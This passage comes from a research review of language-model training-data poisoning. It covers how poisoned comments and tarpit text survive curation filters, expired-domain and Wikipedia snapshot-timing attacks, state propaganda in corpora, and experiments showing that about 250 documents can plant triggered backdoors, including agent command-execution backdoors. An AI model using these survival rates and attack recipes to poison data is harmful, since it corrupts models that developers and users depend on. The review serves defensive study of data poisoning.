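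A perplexity filter, which none of the three text pipelines has, would have caught much of the nonsense. One that Zhang and colleagues tested separately, based on a small language model, accepted only about 1% of the Nepenthes pages after the researchers stripped the HTML code. With the code left in, 68% of the pages generated from books passed, because HTML tags are so predictable that they lower a page's average perplexity. The filter would not catch Poison Fountain's text, which is more predictable than ordinary web text even when measured with larger models.

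### Known attacks and their clean counterparts

Nobody has shown that training on Poison Fountain's output damages a model. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested poison from three published attacks shown to work, and compared each document with its clean counterpart. The first adds a rare word to film reviews as a trigger. The second, TrojanPuzzle, teaches a code-writing model to suggest insecure code. The third, called SUDO in the paper, makes a chatbot answer harmful requests that contain a trigger.

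In every pipeline, the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned version sometimes survived more often. The Gopher rules on their own accepted poisoned TrojanPuzzle files 8 to 10 points more often than clean ones, because the added material made short files longer. SUDO's poisoned examples had an advantage for a similar reason, since they are full, fluent answers while the clean ones are brief refusals.

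The perplexity filter accepted poisoned film reviews 3.4 points less often than clean ones, which fits the earlier observation that a rare trigger stands out in a short text. The difference was zero in the three text pipelines, but this may mean very little, because single review sentences are so short that length rules could reject both versions. All three attacks were also designed for fine-tuning datasets or for specialised classifiers and code models, so they are less natural in a web crawl than the comments in HalfLife. The results are therefore better evidence that filters don't respond to poison than of how much poison would get through.

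### Treating comments separately

Graf and colleagues propose that developers separate comments from the main text before filtering, and either discard them or judge them by separate standards. Existing text extractors partly support this. Resiliparse's documentation lists a setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content, and Trafilatura, which FineWeb uses, has an option to include or exclude comments.

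Discarding comments would stop this route into the corpus wherever the extractor detects them. WordPress sites make up 85% of the pages with comments, so one set of templates would work for many of them. But the corpus could lose a considerable amount of useful text, because forum answers and reader discussions contain explanations that appear nowhere else. DCLM's classifier even uses answers from a discussion forum as its examples of good text.

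If comments were kept but scored separately, a good article would no longer help the comments below it pass the filter. This would help against spam and abuse, but a fluent false claim could still pass, and 37 words give a classifier little evidence. Neither option affects poison on pages that the attacker owns.

### Checking where text comes from

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers give less weight to pages with open comment forms and compare copies of the same page from successive crawls to find new contributions. They also recommend that website owners require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post and moderate repetitive comments. The website owners' measures would leave fewer pages open to attack without any change to the pipeline.

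New comments are normal on a busy site, so they are weak evidence of malicious intent. Comparing crawls would be more useful if the developer looked for the same claim appearing on many unrelated sites within a short period. But an attacker can use a language model to word each comment differently, so the developer would have to compare meanings instead of strings.

Zhang and colleagues propose another source of information, the online communities where people announce poisoning tools and publish their addresses. Checking them takes few resources and doesn't depend on the content looking strange. It led the researchers to several endpoints whose output had reached Common Crawl. It would miss tools that nobody announces, and it is incomplete even for announced ones, because ordinary websites, including those with good reputations among human readers, can pass Poison Fountain's output to crawlers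 under their own addresses.

### Checking whether text is correct

The most direct fix is to test what a document claims or does. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers verify imported functions, program behaviour and factual claims. They also tried to automate their audit with six language models, but agreement with the human labels was discouragingly low, with kappa ranging from 0.16 to 0.57.

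The best of the six models, Kimi-K2, agreed with human reviewers on 80% of the documents. It flagged 59.6% as defective, while people found defects in 68.0%. These figures imply that it caught about 79% of the faulty documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones. Three of the models reported an overall defect rate close to the human one, but they flagged the wrong documents. They were closer to people on false facts and nonexistent functions, which a reader can check immediately, than on broken logic and misused functions, which require following the whole document.

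The models were mostly open ones from 2025, plus a small commercial one, and stronger models may well do better. They could also only read the code, whereas a developer could run it or look up a function in its official package list. But simple lookups need a very complete list. A list the researchers built from half of The Stack marked 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half as invented.

If 500 poisoned pages lay among the 9.8 billion documents left in Dolma 3 after near-duplicate removal, a judge with error rates like Kimi-K2's would remove about 400 of them, along with some 1.8 billion sound documents. Many developers discard more than that for other reasons, so the loss might be acceptable. At one second of GPU time per document, the judging would take about 2.7 million GPU hours, though developers could limit it to documents that the other filters had accepted.

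Correctness checks also work only on claims that can be verified. A judge could find out that the Danube doesn't flow into the Baltic Sea, but whether one brand of car is more comfortable than another has no factual answer. An attacker who wants to plant a preference can therefore avoid stating anything false.

### Pipelines outside public view

Neither group tested a proprietary pipeline. HalfLife's estimate comes from Dolma 3 alone, and Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four public pipelines from published components. Companies that train the largest commercial models may use different filters, which may or may not be better.

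Reflection AI's pipeline filters each kind of page separately. The company moved away from the standard Gopher-style rules to keep technical text. Those rules include the kind that filtered out most of Poison Fountain's text from FineWeb, so the change may remove the main obstacle to poison that resembles documentation.

English and scientific pages that pass the rules also need a high enough score from Reflection AI's own classifiers. No classifier checks mathematics pages. For code, some of the rules remove a page only if its quality score is also low, so poison that scores well would escape those rules. Nobody outside the company knows how its classifiers would score Poison Fountain's output. The company's classifiers agree only weakly with the public ones, and could be stricter or more lenient.

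## What has been found in released web corpora

Researchers have run poisoned data through copies of pipelines to test what would pass if a crawler collected it. They have also searched Common Crawl and open corpora built from it to see what crawlers have collected. They found output from anti-AI tools and a large amount of state media, but their searches were poorly suited to finding data deliberately shaped to pass a filter.

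### Captures in Common Crawl

Zhang and colleagues started from Reddit, where people who run poisoning services and tarpits sometimes publish the addresses. They collected 173 candidate addresses and narrowed them to eight public endpoints that community members had described as serving generated content. They looked for each one in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. An address in Common Crawl's index doesn't prove that the crawler stored any tool output, so they also downloaded every archived page and checked it. Three of the eight endpoints had supplied such output:

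| Endpoint | Captures | Distinct documents | Share of captures that were duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 | 0% |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 | 3% |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 | 69% |
| Total | 704 | 564 | 20% |

Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, and each address in the Nepenthes maze has its own text, so deduplication removes almost nothing from either. The blogger's tarpit reuses a small set of pages, one of which appeared at 13 addresses.

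The tarpit might still contribute the most to a finished corpus. Zhang and colleagues ran the archived pages through their rebuilt FineWeb pipeline, which kept 69.1% of the tarpit's pages and 3.0% of the Nepenthes pages. At those rates, a corpus made from the six crawls would contain about 38 pages from the tarpit and 15 from Nepenthes.

The other five endpoints failed for ordinary reasons, such as one blocking AI crawlers and another building its pages with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. The tools' developers ran all three successful endpoints, so the search found no captures from the independent website owners who pass Poison Fountain's output to crawlers. Common Crawl also holds 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. Zhang and colleagues excluded these because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites, but including them could have raised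 the total several times over.

### One page in FineWeb

FineWeb covers crawls only up to June 2025, and Poison Fountain didn't start until that December. Of the three endpoints, only the Nepenthes maze could therefore appear in it. Common Crawl had captured 53 of the maze's pages in four crawls in 2025. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb's documents from two of those crawls, more than 443 million in total, and found one maze page. Its timestamp matches the Common Crawl capture to the second. FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence, though its text includes phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas".

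The crawl that contained this page held 34 of the captures. With the 3.0% survival rate from the rebuilt pipeline, the expected number of surviving pages is

$$34\times 0.030\approx 1.0$$

The match barely tests the accuracy of the rebuilt pipeline. At that rate, there was a 35% chance of finding no page and a 27% chance of finding two or more. One survivor out of 34 is also compatible with any survival rate from about 0.1% to 15%. The page does prove that tool output can get from a website into a released corpus.

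It is also doubtful whether the page counts as poison. Nepenthes is mainly meant to waste a crawler's time, and a single page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to change a model.

### Buying expired domains

Datasets such as LAION link to images on the web, so anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images linked from it. To estimate the cost, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets in 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset (about 75,000), for about $60 a year.

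The table gives their results for five of the datasets. The last two columns are lower limits.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
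| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |

Older datasets generally contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired when it came out.

To count downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They answered every request with an error message, so nobody received altered pictures. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains and few other files. More than 800 downloads met this test during the study.

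They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. In one version, they paired an unrelated picture with 1,000 captions that mentioned apples, and did the same for nine other objects. A CLIP model trained on the altered data misclassified the chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. In a second version, 90% of the chosen harmless pictures set off a filter for sexual content. Each target required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset. Rerunning the image–caption match filter after downloading might have removed many of these pairs.

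### Timing edits to Wikipedia

Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, Wikimedia made the English ones on fixed dates and copied the articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could predict to within about 30 minutes when Wikimedia would copy most articles. If an attacker edits a page just before it is copied, the false text stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

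"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" used 18 months of Wikipedia edit records, without vandalising any pages, to estimate how many well-timed malicious edits would enter a snapshot before being reverted. About 32% of reversions in those records came more than an hour after the edit. The paper estimated that 6.5% of such edits to English Wikipedia would enter the snapshot. Across 35 other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those languages were easier to poison than English.

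Nobody could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia this way in practice, because the site limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. But someone who wanted to alter a single article could try again at each snapshot. As with the false Danube article, a quality filter would be unlikely to detect the change.

Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order over a period *T*. If moderators take an average time Δ to undo vandalism, the share of articles protected from a single malicious edit is roughly

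$$1-\frac{\Delta}{T}=1-\frac{2.5\ \text{hours}}{24\ \text{hours}}\approx 90\%$$

Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report a change to the procedure.

### Evidence that someone has used expired domains

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They had the original images for CC3M, and only one of its domains with more than ten images met both conditions. Its new owner, a domain squatter, returned an advertisement for every image request.

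By August 2022, 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed, so a change alone is little reason for suspicion. Researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing that looked malicious.

The CC3M search is fairly good evidence that nobody had bought one of its larger domains to poison the dataset. The LAION search is weaker evidence because it covered only a sample and compared CLIP encodings instead of the images. It would have missed a replacement image whose encoding was very close to the original's.

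### Checking files against hashes

Comparing a downloaded image's hash with the original's would reveal a swap, but only two of the ten datasets included hashes when the study began, and most download scripts for those two did not check them. By the 2024 version of the paper, CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets had added hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

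Checking downloaded images against their hashes is optional, and developers have a good reason to skip it. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Enforcing the check would therefore discard about 62% of the available images, most of them probably harmless. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

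Hashes also can't detect poison that was already in a picture when the dataset's creators collected it, such as a Nightshade picture that an artist had published from the start. They would protect against someone buying a domain and replacing its pictures after collection.

### The Pravda network

Propaganda networks could poison models on a much larger scale than tarpits. The best-known candidate is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual European model. Researchers from the American Sunlight Project call the network's apparent strategy "LLM grooming" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

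The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for the network's main English site and found that it had archived about 40,000 pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes it easy to collect but isn't evidence that anyone shaped the text to pass a quality filter.

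DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned propaganda word for word, by giving it the opening of an article and letting it continue. The model was Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The test therefore covered older material:

- The model reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian state outlet RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.
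- It reproduced nothing from a website in the Russian Doppelgänger operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It failed on news pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms. Those pages load their text with scripts, so the archive holds only empty shells. Press releases on the same sites load normally, and the model completed one almost word for word.

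The RT result is strong evidence that some copy of the article was in the training data. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

Searches for such networks can also produce false matches. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and found almost two million documents for 2024 alone. But the matches went back to 2013, years before the network existed, and about two-thirds were in Ukrainian or Slovak. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and unrelated newspapers use the name, so many matches are probably ordinary journalism. Brandizzi classified only about 2.68% as hardcore propaganda.

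### State media in filtered corpora

State media is easier to count because the outlets are known. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched the web addresses in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2, against a database of state outlets. The matching pages, which had passed the corpora's filters, made up 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. They included 8.26 million pages from Russian outlets over the whole period, but that total counts some articles more than once because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl.

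State media's share of pages is much higher in languages with little web text, at 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. These figures include editorially independent broadcasters, but government-controlled outlets produced more than half of the state media pages in both languages.

Among state media pages in English, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. The share of propaganda in a corpus can therefore grow even when propagandists do nothing new.

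*State media control influences large language models* (2026), a *Nature* paper by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, traces reprinted text as well as official websites. Its project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, describes a comparison of 189.5 million Chinese documents in the open corpus CulturaX with known state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million (1.64%) shared enough five-word sequences to count as matches. Among documents that mentioned plenary meetings of the Communist Party, the share was 24%. A match requires only partial overlap, so some matches may quote official text instead of copying it.

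State outlets mostly write for people, and none of these counts shows that they were trying to influence a model or evade a filter.

Developers can exclude sources by name. The pipeline in *TildeOpen LLM* removes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filters Russian text by topic. The same claims can still enter a corpus through other sites. For example, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counts 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Editors may have repeated the linked articles' claims on those pages, though a link alone doesn't put an article's text into a corpus.

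### Training data or live search

A chatbot can repeat propaganda it has never trained on, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. heise online's *Poisoning training data* reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network in 33% of cases. The test doesn't separate what the models had learned in training from what they found by searching, so it can't show that anyone had poisoned their training data.

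Li and colleagues tested live search separately. They gave four existing models state media articles along with questions about disputed territories, and did no further training. Adding the articles lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, compared with using no articles.

A company can block a site from its chatbot's search results at once, but removing the site's influence from a trained model may require retraining. Even in search, blocking has limits. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda, because many came from mainstream sites.

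### Why searches could miss successful evasion

None of these studies reports a document that someone had optimised against a curation filter and that then appeared in a released corpus. How much this should reassure a developer depends on the chance, *p*, that a search would have found such a case if one existed. If the search never raises false alarms, finding nothing changes the odds that a case exists by

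$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times(1-p)$$

If a search that would find 90% of cases finds nothing, the odds that the corpus contains any fall to a tenth of what they were, but a search that would find only 5% leaves the odds almost unchanged. The search for purchased CC3M domains was probably closer to the 90% search, because the researchers had the original pictures and knew what to look for. Searches for optimised text are closer to the 5% search.

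Documents crafted to evade a filter are hard to find in a released corpus, partly because the filter doesn't flag what it accepts and the documents are mixed in with billions of others. Zhang and colleagues tried to trace Poison Fountain's output through distinctive strings, but every error they had confirmed by hand appeared only once across 2,000 documents. The strings that recurred were real names and standard phrases, which also appear in honest text.

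Most searches therefore start from sources that someone has already disclosed, such as Reddit posts or lists of state outlets. An attacker who tests drafts against a filter is unlikely to disclose where the pages are. Even if a researcher found such a page by chance, it would be hard to prove that its author had optimised it for the filter, since many honest pages also score well.

Outsiders also can't search the closed corpora behind most commercial models, so they have to look for traces in the finished models. In a follow-up on the solomonmg website, a co-author of the *Nature* paper reports that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often than older ones. The newer models may have been trained on more state media, or they may only memorise more. Such tests also need a known text to start from and probably work best when that text appears many times,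 so they would find little if an attacker worded every page differently.

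## How many poisoned documents have to survive

A few hundred crafted pages could remain in a released corpus without any of these searches finding them. Whether they would matter depends on how much poison it takes to change a model's behaviour. Early experiments on pretraining expressed this amount as a share of the training data, which made large models look hard to attack. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, even 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, more than most attackers could publish.

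### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of one kind of backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

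The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

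One likely reason is that an invented trigger never appears in clean documents, so extra clean text gives the model no examples that contradict the poison. The lethal dose conjecture is consistent with this explanation. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by clean text.

The pattern also held in experiments that used less compute. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

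The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, and a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 38 times the size of the largest. The result may well hold at that scale, but nobody has published a test of it.

Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, without running them through a curation pipeline. A pipeline would probably have removed many of them. An average document has about 650 random tokens and perhaps 125 tokens of real prose. No model can predict a random choice from 200,000 tokens, roughly the size of that vocabulary, better than one time in 200,000. If the prose alone has a perplexity of 30, the whole document has a perplexity of at least

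$$\exp\left(\frac{650\ln 200{,}000+125\ln 30}{775}\right)\approx 48{,}000$$

when the scoring model uses the same vocabulary. The median for released FineWeb text was 42 under a different model. Most public web pipelines have no perplexity filter, but a jumble of word fragments would also do badly under the language classifier and the rule that requires common function words.

### What survives later training

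To affect a released model, a backdoor also has to survive the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test this for their pretrained models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had tested it a year earlier in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, measuring poison as a share of the corpus. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, including examples of how to refuse harmful requests.

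| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Context extraction | Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger | Persisted, and leaked more than a handcrafted attack on clean models above 1 billion parameters |
| Belief manipulation | Preferring one product, or a false fact, with no trigger | Persisted as a consistent bias |
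| Jailbreak | Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |

The jailbreak poison did affect the models, as the trigger often made them incoherent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, so the negative result may not hold for stronger ones.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues also tested the denial-of-service attack at lower shares of the training data. It persisted clearly at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded with 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens, and failed with 100, which contained about 168,000. The two studies used different documents and measured success at different stages, but the threshold fell between 100,000 and a million tokens in both. This agreement makes the 250-document figure more credible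 for gibberish attacks. The results give no threshold for the other attacks, which Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested only at 0.1%.

### Planting a preference

Graf and colleagues trained models on short questions with answers that favour one company over another, the kind of poison that HalfLife had followed through the filters. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 40 examples for training and 20 for testing. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers then *instruction-tuned* the models by fine-tuning them on clean example conversations.

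They measured preference by checking how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the percentage-point change from a clean model of the same size. Every column uses examples with "User" and "Assistant" labels except the last, which uses examples without labels, the most natural of the three formats tested.

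| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.1%, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 | −0.3 |

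Before tuning, the amount of poison seems to matter more than its share here too. The larger models trained on more text, so the same share gave them more poisoned tokens. A 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% each trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. *Phantom Transfer* found that share mattered for a preference planted in fine-tuning, so the relative importance of amount and share may differ between stages of training.

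Tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% poison, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The clean tuned models' scores ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%, so a 2.6-point shift could easily be chance. Without labels, no measurable shift remained at that size. The unlabeled format, which would look most normal in a comment section, was therefore the least persistent, at least in these small models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found lasting preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but their poison imitated chat transcripts.

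Even the lowest share, 0.001%, is 520,000 tokens for the largest model, or about 10,000 comments of the average length in HalfLife. If the 40 training examples supplied all of them, each appeared about 260 times at that share and about 26,000 times at 0.1%. A real attacker would probably vary the wording, and the experiments don't show whether that would strengthen or weaken the preference.

### When 250 documents were not enough

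The closest 2026 follow-up to the 250-document result isn't a direct replication, because it tested a harder behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an *agent*, a model that runs commands on a user's computer, run an attacker's command when a trigger appears. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put them through three further stages of training on clean data.

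With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never ran the command in five runs covering all three model sizes. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran it on 1.4% of test prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count. With 50,000, the rate was 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter agent but 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Each of these rates comes from a single run, and in the main experiments, changing only the random seed gave results as far apart as 3.8% and 20.0%.

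These failures don't contradict the results of Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour before any later training. Hu and colleagues report the low-count results only after later training began, so the 250 documents may have failed to plant the backdoor, or the later training may have removed it. Hu and colleagues also used shorter documents, of about 200 tokens each, so their 250 documents held roughly an eighth as many tokens as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues.

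The attack was much stronger when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent ran the command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Success rose with model size, whereas in HalfLife the effect that remained after tuning shrank as models grew.

The two studies' results also differ on natural text. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary documents, and it lasted longer than poison written as chat transcripts. HalfLife's unlabelled examples were still questions followed by answers. As Hu and colleagues suggest, plain statements may teach a model something that conversation training doesn't overwrite, but the studies' behaviours and model sizes differ too much for a firm comparison.

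### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

In fine-tuning, adding clean data can unexpectedly reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests included other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael.

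They explain this with a simple regression. Let *a* be how strongly the model links German with the task of listing numbers, and *b* how strongly it links German with the name. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they fix only the sum. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the German influence:

$$a+b\approx 1\ \text{(poisoned)},\qquad a\approx 0\ \text{(clean)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad b\approx 1$$

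Without the clean examples, training tends to put the link on the task, and nothing happens when someone mentions Michael in an unrelated question.

Clean data of the same kind as the poison had the strongest effect, and adding unrelated instructions weakened it. A web corpus contains far more unrelated text, so it's unclear how much these results apply to pretraining. But a test that trains on poison alone, or on too little clean data of the same kind, could seriously underestimate an attack. Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

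If an attacker instead wants to make a model worse in general, the damage depends on the poison's share of the corpus. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's perplexity on clean text rises as a power of that share. A few hundred documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens would therefore do very little overall damage.

### The sums for attacker and defender

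Suppose that 250 documents are enough. HalfLife's estimate is that 0.13% of crawled pages would carry a comment into the finished corpus, so the attacker has to try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013}\approx 190{,}000\ \text{pages}$$

Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments. The number of comments that survive would vary by chance, so a careful attacker might post 7,000 to be reasonably sure that at least 250 survive.

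Now suppose the developer has a corpus of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 99% of poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. It removes

$$0.001\times 10^9=1{,}000{,}000\ \text{clean documents}$$

and leaves two or three poisoned ones. Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, so nobody could confirm the detector's work by reading a sample of what it removed. Still, a million documents is only 0.1% of the corpus, and Dolma 3's example schedule drops 40% of documents for low quality. The developer can afford the loss unless it falls mostly on one valuable kind of text, such as technical documentation.

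However, a false positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic. At Kimi-K2's rate of about 18% on Poison Fountain's output, the filter in this example would wrongly discard 180 million documents.

The share of poison that the detector catches, its *recall*, also determines how much the attacker has to publish. With recall *r*, a fraction 1 − *r* gets through, so leaving 250 documents in the corpus takes 250/(1 − *r*):

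| Recall | Left from 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to leave 250 | Comments to post, if one in 25 survives the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 250 | 6,300 |
| 60% | 100 | 625 | 16,000 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 | 63,000 |
| 99% | 2–3 | 25,000 | 630,000 |

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so few poisoned documents are enough for an attack to work. The table suggests that this standard is too strict when the attacker can publish only a fixed number of documents. A detector with 60% recall would cut 250 documents to 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Near-perfect recall becomes necessary when the attacker can easily publish many more. Even then, each improvement in recall forces the attacker to publish more documents, which takes more effort and makes a moderator more likely to notice.

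Recall measured on known poison may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the filter. SPECTRE caught only 7% of the poison in one adaptive image attack, and a filter with that recall would leave about 232 of 250 poisoned documents in the corpus.

### Effective poison and surviving poison

The estimate of 190,000 pages combines numbers from two different kinds of poison. The 250 comes from documents that consist mostly of random tokens, and the 0.13% comes from short, fluent comments. A valid estimate needs both numbers for the same kind of poison, *k*:

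$$\text{documents to publish}=\frac{n_k}{s_k}$$

Here *n*<sub>k</sub> is how many documents of that kind the model has to see, and *s*<sub>k</sub> is the share of them that survives. For the poison in these experiments, the evidence usually covers only one of the two well:

| Poison | Effect on a model | Survival in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents worked before later training | Not tested in ordinary filters, almost all lost when a model rewrites the text |
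| Claims that favour a company | Clear before tuning, little left at 1.3 billion parameters | Measured for comments, and most claims also survive rewriting |
| Commands for an agent, in plain prose | No effect with 250 documents, strong at 0.1% of the corpus | Not tested, since the researchers added them to FineWeb after its filters |
| Poison Fountain's faulty text | Not tested | Measured, from 0.1% to 50.8% |

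Zhang, Rando and colleagues expected this difference in 2024 but ran no filters to check. They thought the documents for context extraction and belief manipulation would pass most filters, while a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish.

Length is another mismatch. HalfLife's comments were too short to affect a page's scores much, but a comment with 650 random tokens could make up more than a third of the text on a 1,000-word page, and the filters might well reject the page. Splitting the gibberish into short comments would make each page less likely to be rejected, but the attacker might need more of them. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned tokens, 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments of HalfLife's length, which would mean posting more than 200,000. But 250 may still be enough if the attack depends on the number of documents. None of these experiments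 shows which is true.

Repetition could help the attacker. Dolma 3's example schedule includes its best-scoring documents seven times, so 36 poisoned documents in the top tier would appear about 250 times in training. However, repeated copies may have less effect than new documents, and gibberish is unlikely to reach the top tier. A fluent false claim could, but it has no trigger, so contrary text elsewhere in the corpus could counteract it.

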